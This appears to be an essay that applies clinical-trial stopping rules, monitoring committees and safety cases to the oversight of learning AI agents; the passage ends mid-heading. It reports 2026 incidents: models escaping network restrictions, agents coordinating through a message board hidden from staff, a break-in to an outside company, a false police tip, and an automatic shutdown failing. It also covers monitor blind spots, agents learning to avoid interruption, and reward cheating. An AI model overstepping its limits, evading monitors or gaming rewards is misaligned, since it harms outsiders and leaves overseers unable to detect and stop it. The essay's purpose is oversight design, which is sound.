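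Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each arm, and 20% die on standard care. At the first look, 40 of 200 patients on standard care have died. The trial stops for benefit if the new drug's 200 patients have had at most 22 deaths under Pocock, 16 under Haybittle–Peto or nine under O'Brien–Fleming. At the last look, with 200 deaths on standard care, the new drug's limits are 158, 166 and 164 deaths, in the same order. A trial that ended with 160 deaths on the new drug would succeed under Haybittle–Peto and O'Brien–Fleming but fail under Pocock, which is stricter at the last look because it is easier to meet at the early ones.

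O'Brien–Fleming also needs few extra patients. In the A/B simulations, adding one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 per arm to between 502 and 519, depending on the allowed reasons for stopping.

### Looking at any time

All three rules assume a schedule, but looks don't always happen on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method called alpha spending. Researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% they may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. A simple plan spreads it evenly, allowing a total of 1% at 20% of the data and 1.5% at 30%. Another plan, modelled on O'Brien–Fleming, allows only about 0.001% at 20% of the data. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* notes that with such a plan researchers don't strictly need to fix the number or timing of looks in advance. But they must not add a look because the results have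 started to seem interesting, since that brings back the original problem.

Some methods remain valid even then. They descend from a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used his test for quality control during the Second World War, but clinical trial researchers never adopted it widely, possibly because it can run forever without reaching a decision. This is not a drawback when monitoring an agent that runs indefinitely.

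Here is a monitor of this kind for an agent whose risk of harm should be at most 1 in 10,000 per action. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each harmless action multiplies the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.99, and each harm multiplies it by 100. The monitor halts the agent if the score reaches 20. When the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000, the score stays level on average:

0.9999 × (0.99 ÷ 0.9999) + 0.0001 × 100 = 1

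A score that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the run lasts or how often anyone checks it. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

If the first harm comes within the first 162 actions, this monitor halts the agent at once. After a long clean record, however, it is dangerously slow to react. After 10,000 harmless actions, the score is so low that the agent would have to do 23 harms in quick succession before the monitor halted it. If the environment may change, the designer can keep the score from falling below 1, as in the control charts that E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The monitor then halts the agent at the first harm, whenever it comes, but an agent that meets its target exactly will also trigger it about once every 10,000 actions. That rate is acceptable when the harm is irreversible.

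### Stopping for harm

A trial usually needs weaker evidence to cross its boundary for harm than its boundary for benefit. If researchers wrongly declare a benefit, doctors may give patients a useless drug for years, whereas wrongly stopping for harm loses a drug that nobody yet knew to be useful. Researchers also don't need to prove that a new drug is harmful to justify withdrawing it, because there is little reason to keep exposing people to a drug that is clearly unlikely to help.

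Looser boundaries do end some trials that should continue. If trials analyzed their data five times and stopped for harm whenever the new drug was significantly worse at the ordinary 5% level, about 7% of trials of drugs just as good as the comparison would stop by mistake. That is half of the 14% above, because only differences that make the new drug look worse count.

The argument for a loose boundary weakens when the treatment is already in wide use. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, because people with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. In its main comparison, patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs received either that drug or a placebo.

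In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). At the placebo group's death rate, about 37 fewer patients on the drugs would have died. The third drug, moricizine, was tested in a follow-up trial that stopped in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of 660 who did not take it.

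A hint of harm might not have persuaded doctors to give up drugs they believed in. Future patients therefore had an interest in the trial continuing until its result was convincing, while the participants taking the drugs had an interest in it stopping sooner.

A stopping rule based on heartbeats would never have halted CAST, because by that measure the drugs were working. Monitors on learning agents can fail in the same way. If an agent learns to raise a score and its monitor tracks the same score, the monitor will show progress while the agent does damage that the score omits. The monitor has to measure the harm itself, or a proxy whose link to the harm has been tested.

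### Exaggerated benefits

A boundary controls how often a useless drug passes, but it doesn't make the estimated benefit accurate, and stopping early tends to inflate that estimate. In the example above, a trial can stop at the first Haybittle–Peto look only if deaths fall from 40 to 16 or fewer, a cut of at least 60%. If the drug really cuts deaths by 20%, every trial that stops there will estimate a benefit at least three times the true one.

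Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 trials that had stopped early because the treatment appeared beneficial. According to the summary in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, the trials had recruited an average of 63% of their planned patients, and half had stopped after 66 or fewer outcome events. The median reduction in risk was 47%, which few treatments achieve, and the reported effects were larger in trials with fewer events.

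A stronger test compares these trials with others that asked the same question. Bassler, Briel and colleagues did this in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), a study whose protocol Briel, Lane and colleagues (2009) had published a year earlier. They matched 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had not, covering 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So where completed trials found a 20% reduction in risk, a stopped trial would typically report about 43%:

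0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57, a reduction of 43%

The gaps were largest in trials that stopped with fewer than 500 events, and a formal stopping rule did not prevent them. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

The comparison probably overstates the bias somewhat. Trials often run to the end because their early results were unimpressive, so the average of the trials that weren't stopped falls below the true effect. But this selection cannot easily explain the pattern in small trials, where a run of luck has the most influence.

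Anyone who improves an agent by trying many changes and keeping those that do well early should expect the same bias. The changes may still be good on average, but their measured gains will add up to more than the real improvement. Testing the kept changes again on new users gives a less biased estimate.

### Present participants and future patients

Suppose that, partway through a trial, there is an 80% chance that the new drug raises the success rate by five percentage points and a 20% chance that it lowers the rate by the same amount. The trial could enroll another 800 patients, half on each drug, and would then show which drug is better. Or it could stop now, and all 800 could have the new drug.

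Loss to the 400 who get the old drug if the trial continues: 400 × (0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05) = 12 successes

Loss to each future patient if it stops: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 successes

Continuing gives more successes overall if more than 1,200 future patients will rely on the answer, and for a common disease there may be millions. But the 12 lost successes fall on people who joined partly because they trusted their doctors to look after them, and the total doesn't show whether it is fair to ask this of them.

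Under clinical equipoise, the trial may continue only while some informed experts would still recommend the old drug. But researchers normally keep interim results secret, so experts outside the trial may go on disagreeing only because they haven't seen the evidence that would change their minds. It would be fairer to base the test on what those experts would recommend if they saw the results today. Someone has to make that judgment for them, and this is one task of a data monitoring committee.

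Stopping a trial early doesn't necessarily spare people from further experiments. In *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials*, Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues (2013) designed a study of whether researchers start or continue trials on a question after another trial has stopped early for benefit. If the first result convinces too few people, later trials assign new participants to the same treatments, as happened with later babies in the ECMO trials. A wrong result can also persist if it convinces everyone, because nobody runs the trial that would correct it.

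An agent's operators can often avoid the worst of this conflict. They can stop the agent from trying a setting on new users, give everyone the routine that looks best, and keep collecting results from those already exposed. This provides less information than a full comparison, but they can restart the test later if doubts return. If a setting might do permanent harm, however, future users' interest in a precise estimate of the harm could hardly justify exposing more people to it.

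### The first irreversible harm

A statistical boundary can trigger a stop only after several harms have been observed. CAST could stop because deaths accumulated across many patients, but an agent with one continuing history may not survive its first harm. Even the strictest monitor described above, which halts at the first harm, acts after that harm has happened, so a stopping rule cannot prevent an agent's first fall into a trap, only later ones.

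Counting events that precede permanent harm can help operators decide when to stop an agent. If a permission check blocks an agent's attempt to use a credential that its task doesn't require, the operators learn about the behavior before it does any harm. Suppose one such attempt in 100 gets past the check and does permanent harm. An operator who halts the agent at the first attempt accepts a 1% chance that the harm has already happened. If the operator waits for 20 attempts to be more confident that there is a pattern, the chance rises to about 18%.

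This works only for harms that give warning. An agent may delete a live volume it mistakes for a test copy without first using a forbidden credential or making a failed attempt. The fialuridine patients looked well for weeks. Where no precursor is known, protection has to come from restricting what the agent can do, because a monitor will have nothing to detect in time.

### How long harm goes unnoticed

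Once harm has begun, the damage depends on how long the agent keeps acting:

expected further harms = actions per hour × risk per action × hours of delay

If an agent takes 100 actions an hour, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, a one-hour delay in stopping it adds 0.01 expected harms, and a delay of 72 days (1,728 hours) adds about 17.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives times for some parts of the delay. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof therefore lies with those who want to continue, as it does under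 a loose boundary for harm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

The last part is the time between a decision to stop and the stop itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision, and also if the system itself goes down. Altogether, these targets add up to just over an hour, or about 100 actions by the agent in the example. Stopping the agent without waiting for a person can shorten this. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

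Even 35 seconds is too long for some actions. The PocketOS deletion took nine.

Targets also depend on everything working. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Because most of the delay came after the alert, designers should test the whole chain, including the stop, by triggering it on purpose.

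A more serious gap is that the 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system flags something. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents worked together for months, leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about, before they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, but a response time can't apply to behaviour that the system misses.

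The 72 days in the calculation come from a real case. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an internal test. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, filled in the police department's tip form as an invented witness who claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page contained no description to match. Claude's instructions prohibited it from logging in, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms.

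According to a police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic told the department about the tip on 7 October and said it had discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains the delay. Anthropic began reviewing old test records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered lower-risk until last. That order is sensible, but it means that harms from actions the designers misjudged as harmless take the longest to discover.

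The tip went to a spam folder and no detective saw it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems a fair description of what happened, but it is less reassuring about what could have happened, because the Philadelphia spam filter that caught the tip was not part of Anthropic's safety plan. The 17 expected harms illustrate what 72 days can allow and are not an estimate for this test, but Novaknown reports a related case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. If somebody had noticed the first one promptly, they might have prevented the other 19.

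Another harm took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the relevant records, and Anthropic found them only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. Keeping complete logs made this possible, but logs shorten the delay in finding a harm only if someone reviews them.

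Designers who cannot speed up detection can delay the effects of an agent's actions. If the monitor needs one hour to check outgoing messages, they could wait in a queue for two hours, much as Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours. Designers could also limit how many unreviewed actions the agent may take before it must stop. With a limit of 1,000, the agent in the example would cause at most 0.1 expected harms before a review, even if the reviewers took 72 days. Anthropic took a blunter approach and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

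### When stopping does harm

Stopping a drug can injure the patient. Someone who has taken high doses of steroids for months may become dangerously ill if they stop suddenly, because the body has reduced its own production of the hormones the drug replaces, so doctors lower the dose gradually. Ending a trial therefore involves deciding separately whether to recruit more patients, whether to keep treating the current ones, and how long to follow them afterwards. Some of the fialuridine patients developed severe liver damage only after the investigators had stopped the drug, so investigators should keep observing patients after treatment ends.

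An agent's operators can stop it from exploring while it carries on with its established routine, or stop it from acting while they continue to record what happens. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's records may leave some customers in the old system, some in the new one and a few in neither. It would be safer to let it finish, or to have it save its work at points from which someone else could continue.

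Whether to pause on an uncertain alert depends on how much harm the pause would do. Suppose one alert in 20 is real, and ignoring a real one causes 1,000 units of damage. Ignoring an alert then causes 50 units of damage on average. Pausing a training run probably does less damage than that, since the run can resume the next day, so it makes sense for OpenAI's system to halt output when the system fails. Halting by default would be reckless for a power-grid controller if its sudden absence could black out a city. That controller needs a simple backup routine that can take over within seconds, and its designers have to test the handover before the agent explores anything.

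Interruptions can also change what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. The robot may learn to underestimate the reward for going outside, and stay in even on dry days. In other settings, an agent might learn to avoid whatever leads people to interrupt it, including behaviour that lets them see what it is doing.

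Orseau and Armstrong show that some learning algorithms avoid this bias. Q-learning, for example, estimates each action's value by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, so an interruption at the next step does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, even if an interruption forced it, so it needs a small modification to avoid the bias. The proof covers agents that can explore every state repeatedly, which they cannot do where there are traps.

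## Who approves, monitors and halts the experiment

The people running an experiment are badly placed to apply its stopping rule, because they may have spent years on an idea that stopping could end. Drug trials therefore divide the power to start, monitor and stop an experiment among people with different interests. In 2026, companies that train learning agents began to set up a similar division, mostly among their own staff.

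### How trials divide power

A trial's protocol specifies the question, who may take part, which outcome counts and when the trial ends. Researchers register its main points publicly before the first patient joins, so that nobody can redefine the trial after seeing the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 published before 2000 found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Someone also needs to check the published results against the protocol. COMPare, a project at Oxford, did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found misreported outcomes serious enough to need a correction in 58 of them.

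An ethics committee reads the protocol and can refuse it, which protects participants from investigators who value the answer too highly. Starting in 1932, doctors at the US Public Health Service watched hundreds of Black men in Alabama go untreated for syphilis, and they continued long after penicillin became the standard cure. A panel made up mostly of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and chose to continue it. The study ended in 1972, after a newspaper exposed it, and two years later Congress required review boards for federally funded research.

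Ethics committees review plans but seldom see results as they arrive. A data monitoring committee, independent of the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial), reviews those results. In a blinded trial, only this committee and its statisticians see each group's results while the trial is running. Investigators who knew that the new drug was slightly ahead might stop enrolling their sickest patients, for fear that these patients would be assigned to the other group. The committee usually only recommends stopping, and the sponsor decides, although a sponsor that ignored the advice would have trouble justifying that to the regulator.

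The sponsor must also report harm to the regulator by a deadline, which under the usual international rules is seven days for an unexpected drug reaction that is fatal or life-threatening and 15 days for other serious unexpected reactions. Without a deadline, a sponsor could keep delaying its report until it is more certain. In the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474, a volunteer went into hospital on the evening of 10 January 2016, and staff gave the others in his group their next dose the following morning. The French regulator learned of the case on 14 January. Government inspectors later criticised the extra dose and the delay in reporting.

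The regulator can stop a trial against the sponsor's wishes, and it sees reports from competing companies. If three companies testing similar drugs each have one patient with liver failure, each company may blame bad luck, but the regulator can see all three cases.

These layers still miss things. Regulators and ethics committees had approved both BIA 10-2474 and TGN1412.

### Approving classes of action

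When an agent runs 3,000 experiments a day, the committee has to approve classes of action rather than individual experiments, because reading each one for a minute would take 50 hours. For each class, the committee specifies what the agent may do, to whom, within what range, how often, and how someone would undo it. Anything outside the approved classes needs fresh approval, even if the agent is confident that it is harmless.

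Software outside the agent should decide which class an action belongs to, because an agent that classifies its own actions can approve an action by mislabelling it. Spot checks are likely to catch only frequent errors. A reviewer who checks 50 actions a day has a 97% chance of finding an error within a week if 1 in 100 actions is in the wrong class, but only a 36% chance of finding one in 90 days if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

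The committee should count the risk of each action toward the experiment's total risk limit when the agent acts, whether or not harm follows. The limit also has to cover everything else the organisation does to the same people. Otherwise the organisation could split one risky experiment into ten and get the full limit for each.

A learning agent must see its results to learn, so they cannot be reserved for a data monitoring committee, as interim results are in a clinical trial. Designers can still measure harm separately from the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks dangerous actions in tests. The company modified the version used in training so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it.

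To be independent, the monitor also needs evidence beyond the agent's own account of events, just as a trial committee needs more than the investigator's summary. When Anthropic checked its new monitors against past incidents, it found that those that read a model's reasoning would have missed one serious case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### A specimen protocol

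Suppose a housing association wants an agent to learn how to heat 1,500 flats with less gas. The agent will make two experimental changes per flat per day for 90 winter days, or 270,000 in all. The approving committee sets the budget at 0.001 expected cases of lasting harm to a person, so the chance of any such harm is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Class of action | Uses | Estimated risk per use | Budget used |
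|---|---|---|---|
| Move the target temperature by up to 1°C, never below 19°C | 261,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00026 |
| Start the morning heating up to an hour late | 9,000 | 1 in 20 million | 0.00045 |
| Lower the temperature of stored hot water | None | Too uncertain | Not approved |
| Switch off a boiler | None | Not needed | Agent has no access |
| Reserve for new classes | | | 0.00029 |

A risk of 1 in a billion is too small to measure directly, so the engineers multiply two estimates. For a small temperature change, they estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance that the flat falls below 16°C despite a backup thermostat, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that this does someone lasting harm before the heat returns. For a late start, they estimate a higher chance of the flat getting that cold, 1 in 2,000.

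The rest of the protocol could read:

1. The agent may experiment only in flats whose adult tenants have agreed, and never where there is a baby, a frail person or anyone whose illness makes cold dangerous.
2. A committee of two tenants, a doctor, a heating engineer and a statistician approves each class. None of them gains if the project saves gas.
3. Two monitors who don't report to the project manager watch separate temperature sensors, which the agent cannot alter. Either can return any flat to the ordinary heating schedule without asking permission.
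4. All experiments stop if the monitors lose their sensor data, if anyone is injured, or if the forecast is below −5°C.
5. The association tells the monitors about any flat below 16°C within an hour, and tells the committee and the safety regulator about any injury within seven days.
6. Experiments end after 90 days. Monitoring continues for another month.

Cold flats serve as the warning sign. The estimates predict about seven over the whole experiment, fewer than three of them from small temperature changes. Suppose small changes produce three cold flats in the first week, after about 20,000 uses. The engineers had predicted 0.2, and luck alone would produce three or more about once in 900 such weeks. If the new rate is right, the remaining 241,000 uses would spend more than three times the whole budget:

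241,000 × (3 ÷ 20,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0036

The monitors should halt that class although nobody has been hurt.

Suppose the agent proposes turning down the heating in flats whose tenants are away for the day. The engineers estimate a risk of 1 in 10 million per use, so 1,000 uses would take 0.0001 from the reserve, and the committee could reasonably approve this, starting with ten flats. The agent also proposes storing hot water at a lower temperature in 20 buildings. Legionella bacteria grow in lukewarm water and can cause a fatal pneumonia, often days after exposure. Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per building, this proposal would use twice the entire budget. The agent would record the gas saving on the first day but might never receive data on the illness.

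The multiplication is the weak point because one event could make both parts of the estimate wrong. A power cut in a cold week, for example, could chill hundreds of flats at once and delay the engineers who would normally restore the heat. The weather rule exists for that reason. A committee's review is inadequate if it accepts the figures without asking what could make them all wrong at once.

### The pauses of 2026

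AI companies had no such protocol for their own training runs in 2026, when several of their models took unauthorised actions in outside computer systems. The companies worked out many of the rules while the experiments were stopped.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It restarted research workloads one at a time and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI said it also required an alignment test before wider staff use of its Astra model. These steps resemble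 approval by class, followed by a small first dose.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It resumed training on 1 October. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Stopping was the cautious choice each time, but outsiders cannot check whether a company is confident, and nobody outside OpenAI had to agree before training resumed.

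Anthropic gave a more specific condition for restarting. In April, before the summer's incidents became public, it had frozen changes to its production training environments for about a month. An environment is a task that a model practises on, together with its scoring. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and each one it fixed had to pass a new review before returning to use. After the incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that most training had resumed but some environments were still awaiting human review.

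It also asked outside testers to accept conditions before they resumed. A clinical trial protocol would set such conditions before the first patient enrolled. Testers were to check the test environment's isolation before every evaluation, state in each prompt what the model may and may not touch, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. They were also to confirm that each task could be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

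OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders investigate incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an OpenAI incident. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. Anthropic says it runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. It also says METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

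The Anthropic investigation was useful before it had properly begun, because the company found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. That incident dated from January, and Anthropic's first search had missed it. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in how they weighed evidence, and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a company's first explanation of its own accident will often favor the company, which is a good reason to have someone outside it write a separate account.

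### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). For the heating agent, the main claim might be that no flat will become dangerously cold because of an experiment. The argument would be that the agent cannot set a target below 19°C and that a backup thermostat restores the heat if something else fails. The evidence would include the thermostats' failure records and a test of the agent's permissions. The argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The paper criticises one published AI example for attaching evidence to a claim with no argument between them.

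Their larger complaint is that people working on AI often wait until a model is finished to judge whether it is safe to release, and then rely on testers having found no problem. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system retires. Aircraft engineers, for example, rely on decisions made throughout the design and treat a test flight without a crash as only one piece of evidence. Starting early is especially important for exploration because training is itself the hazardous experiment, and a safety case written just before release comes after the agent has already explored.

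OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes OpenAI's procedure. A colleague from another team writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.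 If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

The dissent report, in which one person attacks the safety case, may be the best idea here. A badly run safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A dissent report reduces that danger, as long as its writer's career does not depend on the run going ahead.

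The procedure lacks some of the rules that a trial has. The company must notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, but the account mentions no fixed deadline. It also mentions no limit on the total risk, so leaders could approve 20 runs that each look acceptable without ever adding up their risks.

The method may also not suit very general agents. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system and describe the conditions in which it will operate. This is manageable for 1,500 flats but much harder for an agent that can write its own software and use any website, because its surroundings include most of what people do online. Restricting such an agent to a few classes of action makes the safety case easier to write but makes the agent less valuable.

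### The EU's rules for tests on the public

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a law on AI trials. Article 60 covers companies that want to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions, outside a supervised regulatory sandbox, before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and those used as safety components in heating supply.

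The company must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. A test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. Some law enforcement tests don't require consent because asking for it would make the test impossible, but those tests must not harm the people involved. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can make unannounced inspections.

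If a serious incident occurs, the company must fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test. It generally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident to report it, but only 10 days if someone died and 2 days if critical infrastructure was seriously and irreversibly disrupted. A near miss does not count as a serious incident, so a company would not have to report three dangerously cold flats if everyone in them recovered.

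One condition is that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is stricter than the rules in medicine, where no drug trial could meet an equivalent condition because nobody can untake a drug. But reversing a decision may not undo its harm, since a bank may approve a wrongly refused loan only after the applicant has lost the house. The condition therefore protects people fully only if someone can step in before the decision takes effect.

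Under the AI Act, a company may treat its test plan as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, unless national law rules out approval by silence. American drug trials have a similar 30-day rule, but an ethics committee must also approve them. The AI Act keeps existing requirements for ethical review but adds none of its own, so in some countries a test could begin before anyone outside the company had properly read the plan.

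In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's proposal for that amendment left these testing conditions unchanged and extended the procedure to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 60 would not have governed the training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic paused. It applies to planned tests of particular high-risk systems on the public, and the Act generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Other parts of the Act require developers of the most capable general models to manage serious risks. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its duties in the EU and California, applies to models released to the public and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier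 AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute offers expertise but does not seek to impose requirements.

### Are committees worth the wait?

Researchers have complained about ethics committees for decades, with some justification. Lee Green and colleagues submitted one low-risk study of primary care to the committees of 43 American veterans' clinics. One committee exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 insisted on a full one, and one rejected it as too dangerous. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The committees were all given the same study, so real differences in risk cannot explain most of the disagreement.

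In 2011, Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American ethics committees and found plenty of evidence of inconsistency and delay, but little about whether the committees protect participants. The committees may deter researchers from writing the worst proposals, but nobody counts proposals that were never written. Anyone who copies the system for learning agents would be relying on it for a main benefit that researchers have barely measured.

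Approving actions by class partly answers the complaint that review is slow. While the committee spends three weeks on a new class, the agent can keep taking actions in the classes already approved, so the delay postpones only the gains from the new class. The committee can also match its effort to the possible harm. If a proposed action is easy to undo and affects nobody outside the company, one reviewer could approve it the same day.

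Agents also make it easier to measure whether review works. A company can slip proposals with known flaws into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose one proposed class in 50 has a serious flaw that would cause $1 million in damage, and the committee catches half of these. Review then prevents an average of $10,000 in damage per proposal, so it is worthwhile if the delay and the reviewers' time cost less than that. The committee should not weigh irreversible harm to people against these costs, but its detection rate is still worth knowing in such cases.

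Early evidence from the companies is mixed. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Overloaded reviewers are no more reliable than overloaded mentors, so limiting how many new classes the agent may propose each week would be safer than asking the same reviewers to read faster.

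### Reviewers who work for the company

Most of the people who can stop an AI training run work for the company that wants it to continue. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The September guidelines provide a stronger check by giving individual executives a veto, so one worried person can stop a run. But those executives are also responsible for the company's progress and may own shares in the company.

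Outside monitoring depends on how much access the company grants, as OpenAI's programme for independent assessors shows. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access like that of employees. In November the company named four organisations, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers found the access far narrower than promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects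 to deepen the arrangement.

The approved list is a serious flaw because an assessor needs to hear from employees who think a run is dangerous, and those employees may not want the company to know about the conversation. Anthropic has gone further, at least on paper. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that, in addition to the investigation agreement, the company has given METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

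Defenders of these programmes can fairly reply that drug companies also choose and pay the members of their data monitoring committees, and that many medical ethics committees are businesses that charge sponsors for reviews. These committees work tolerably well because their members have little to gain from a particular result, their duties are in writing, and a regulator oversees them. Outside assessors also know things that a distant regulator would not. It would be a mistake to reject them because the company pays or invites them.

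Assessors do not yet have the role of a data monitoring committee. For that, they would need live results instead of a selection, a fixed term that the company cannot cut short, and the right to publish a recommendation to stop. The company could keep the final decision, as trial sponsors do, but it would have to explain publicly any refusal to follow the recommendation. METR's agreement with Anthropic does not meet the second requirement, because an extension needs both sides' consent, although Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary.

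### Rivals who may not wait

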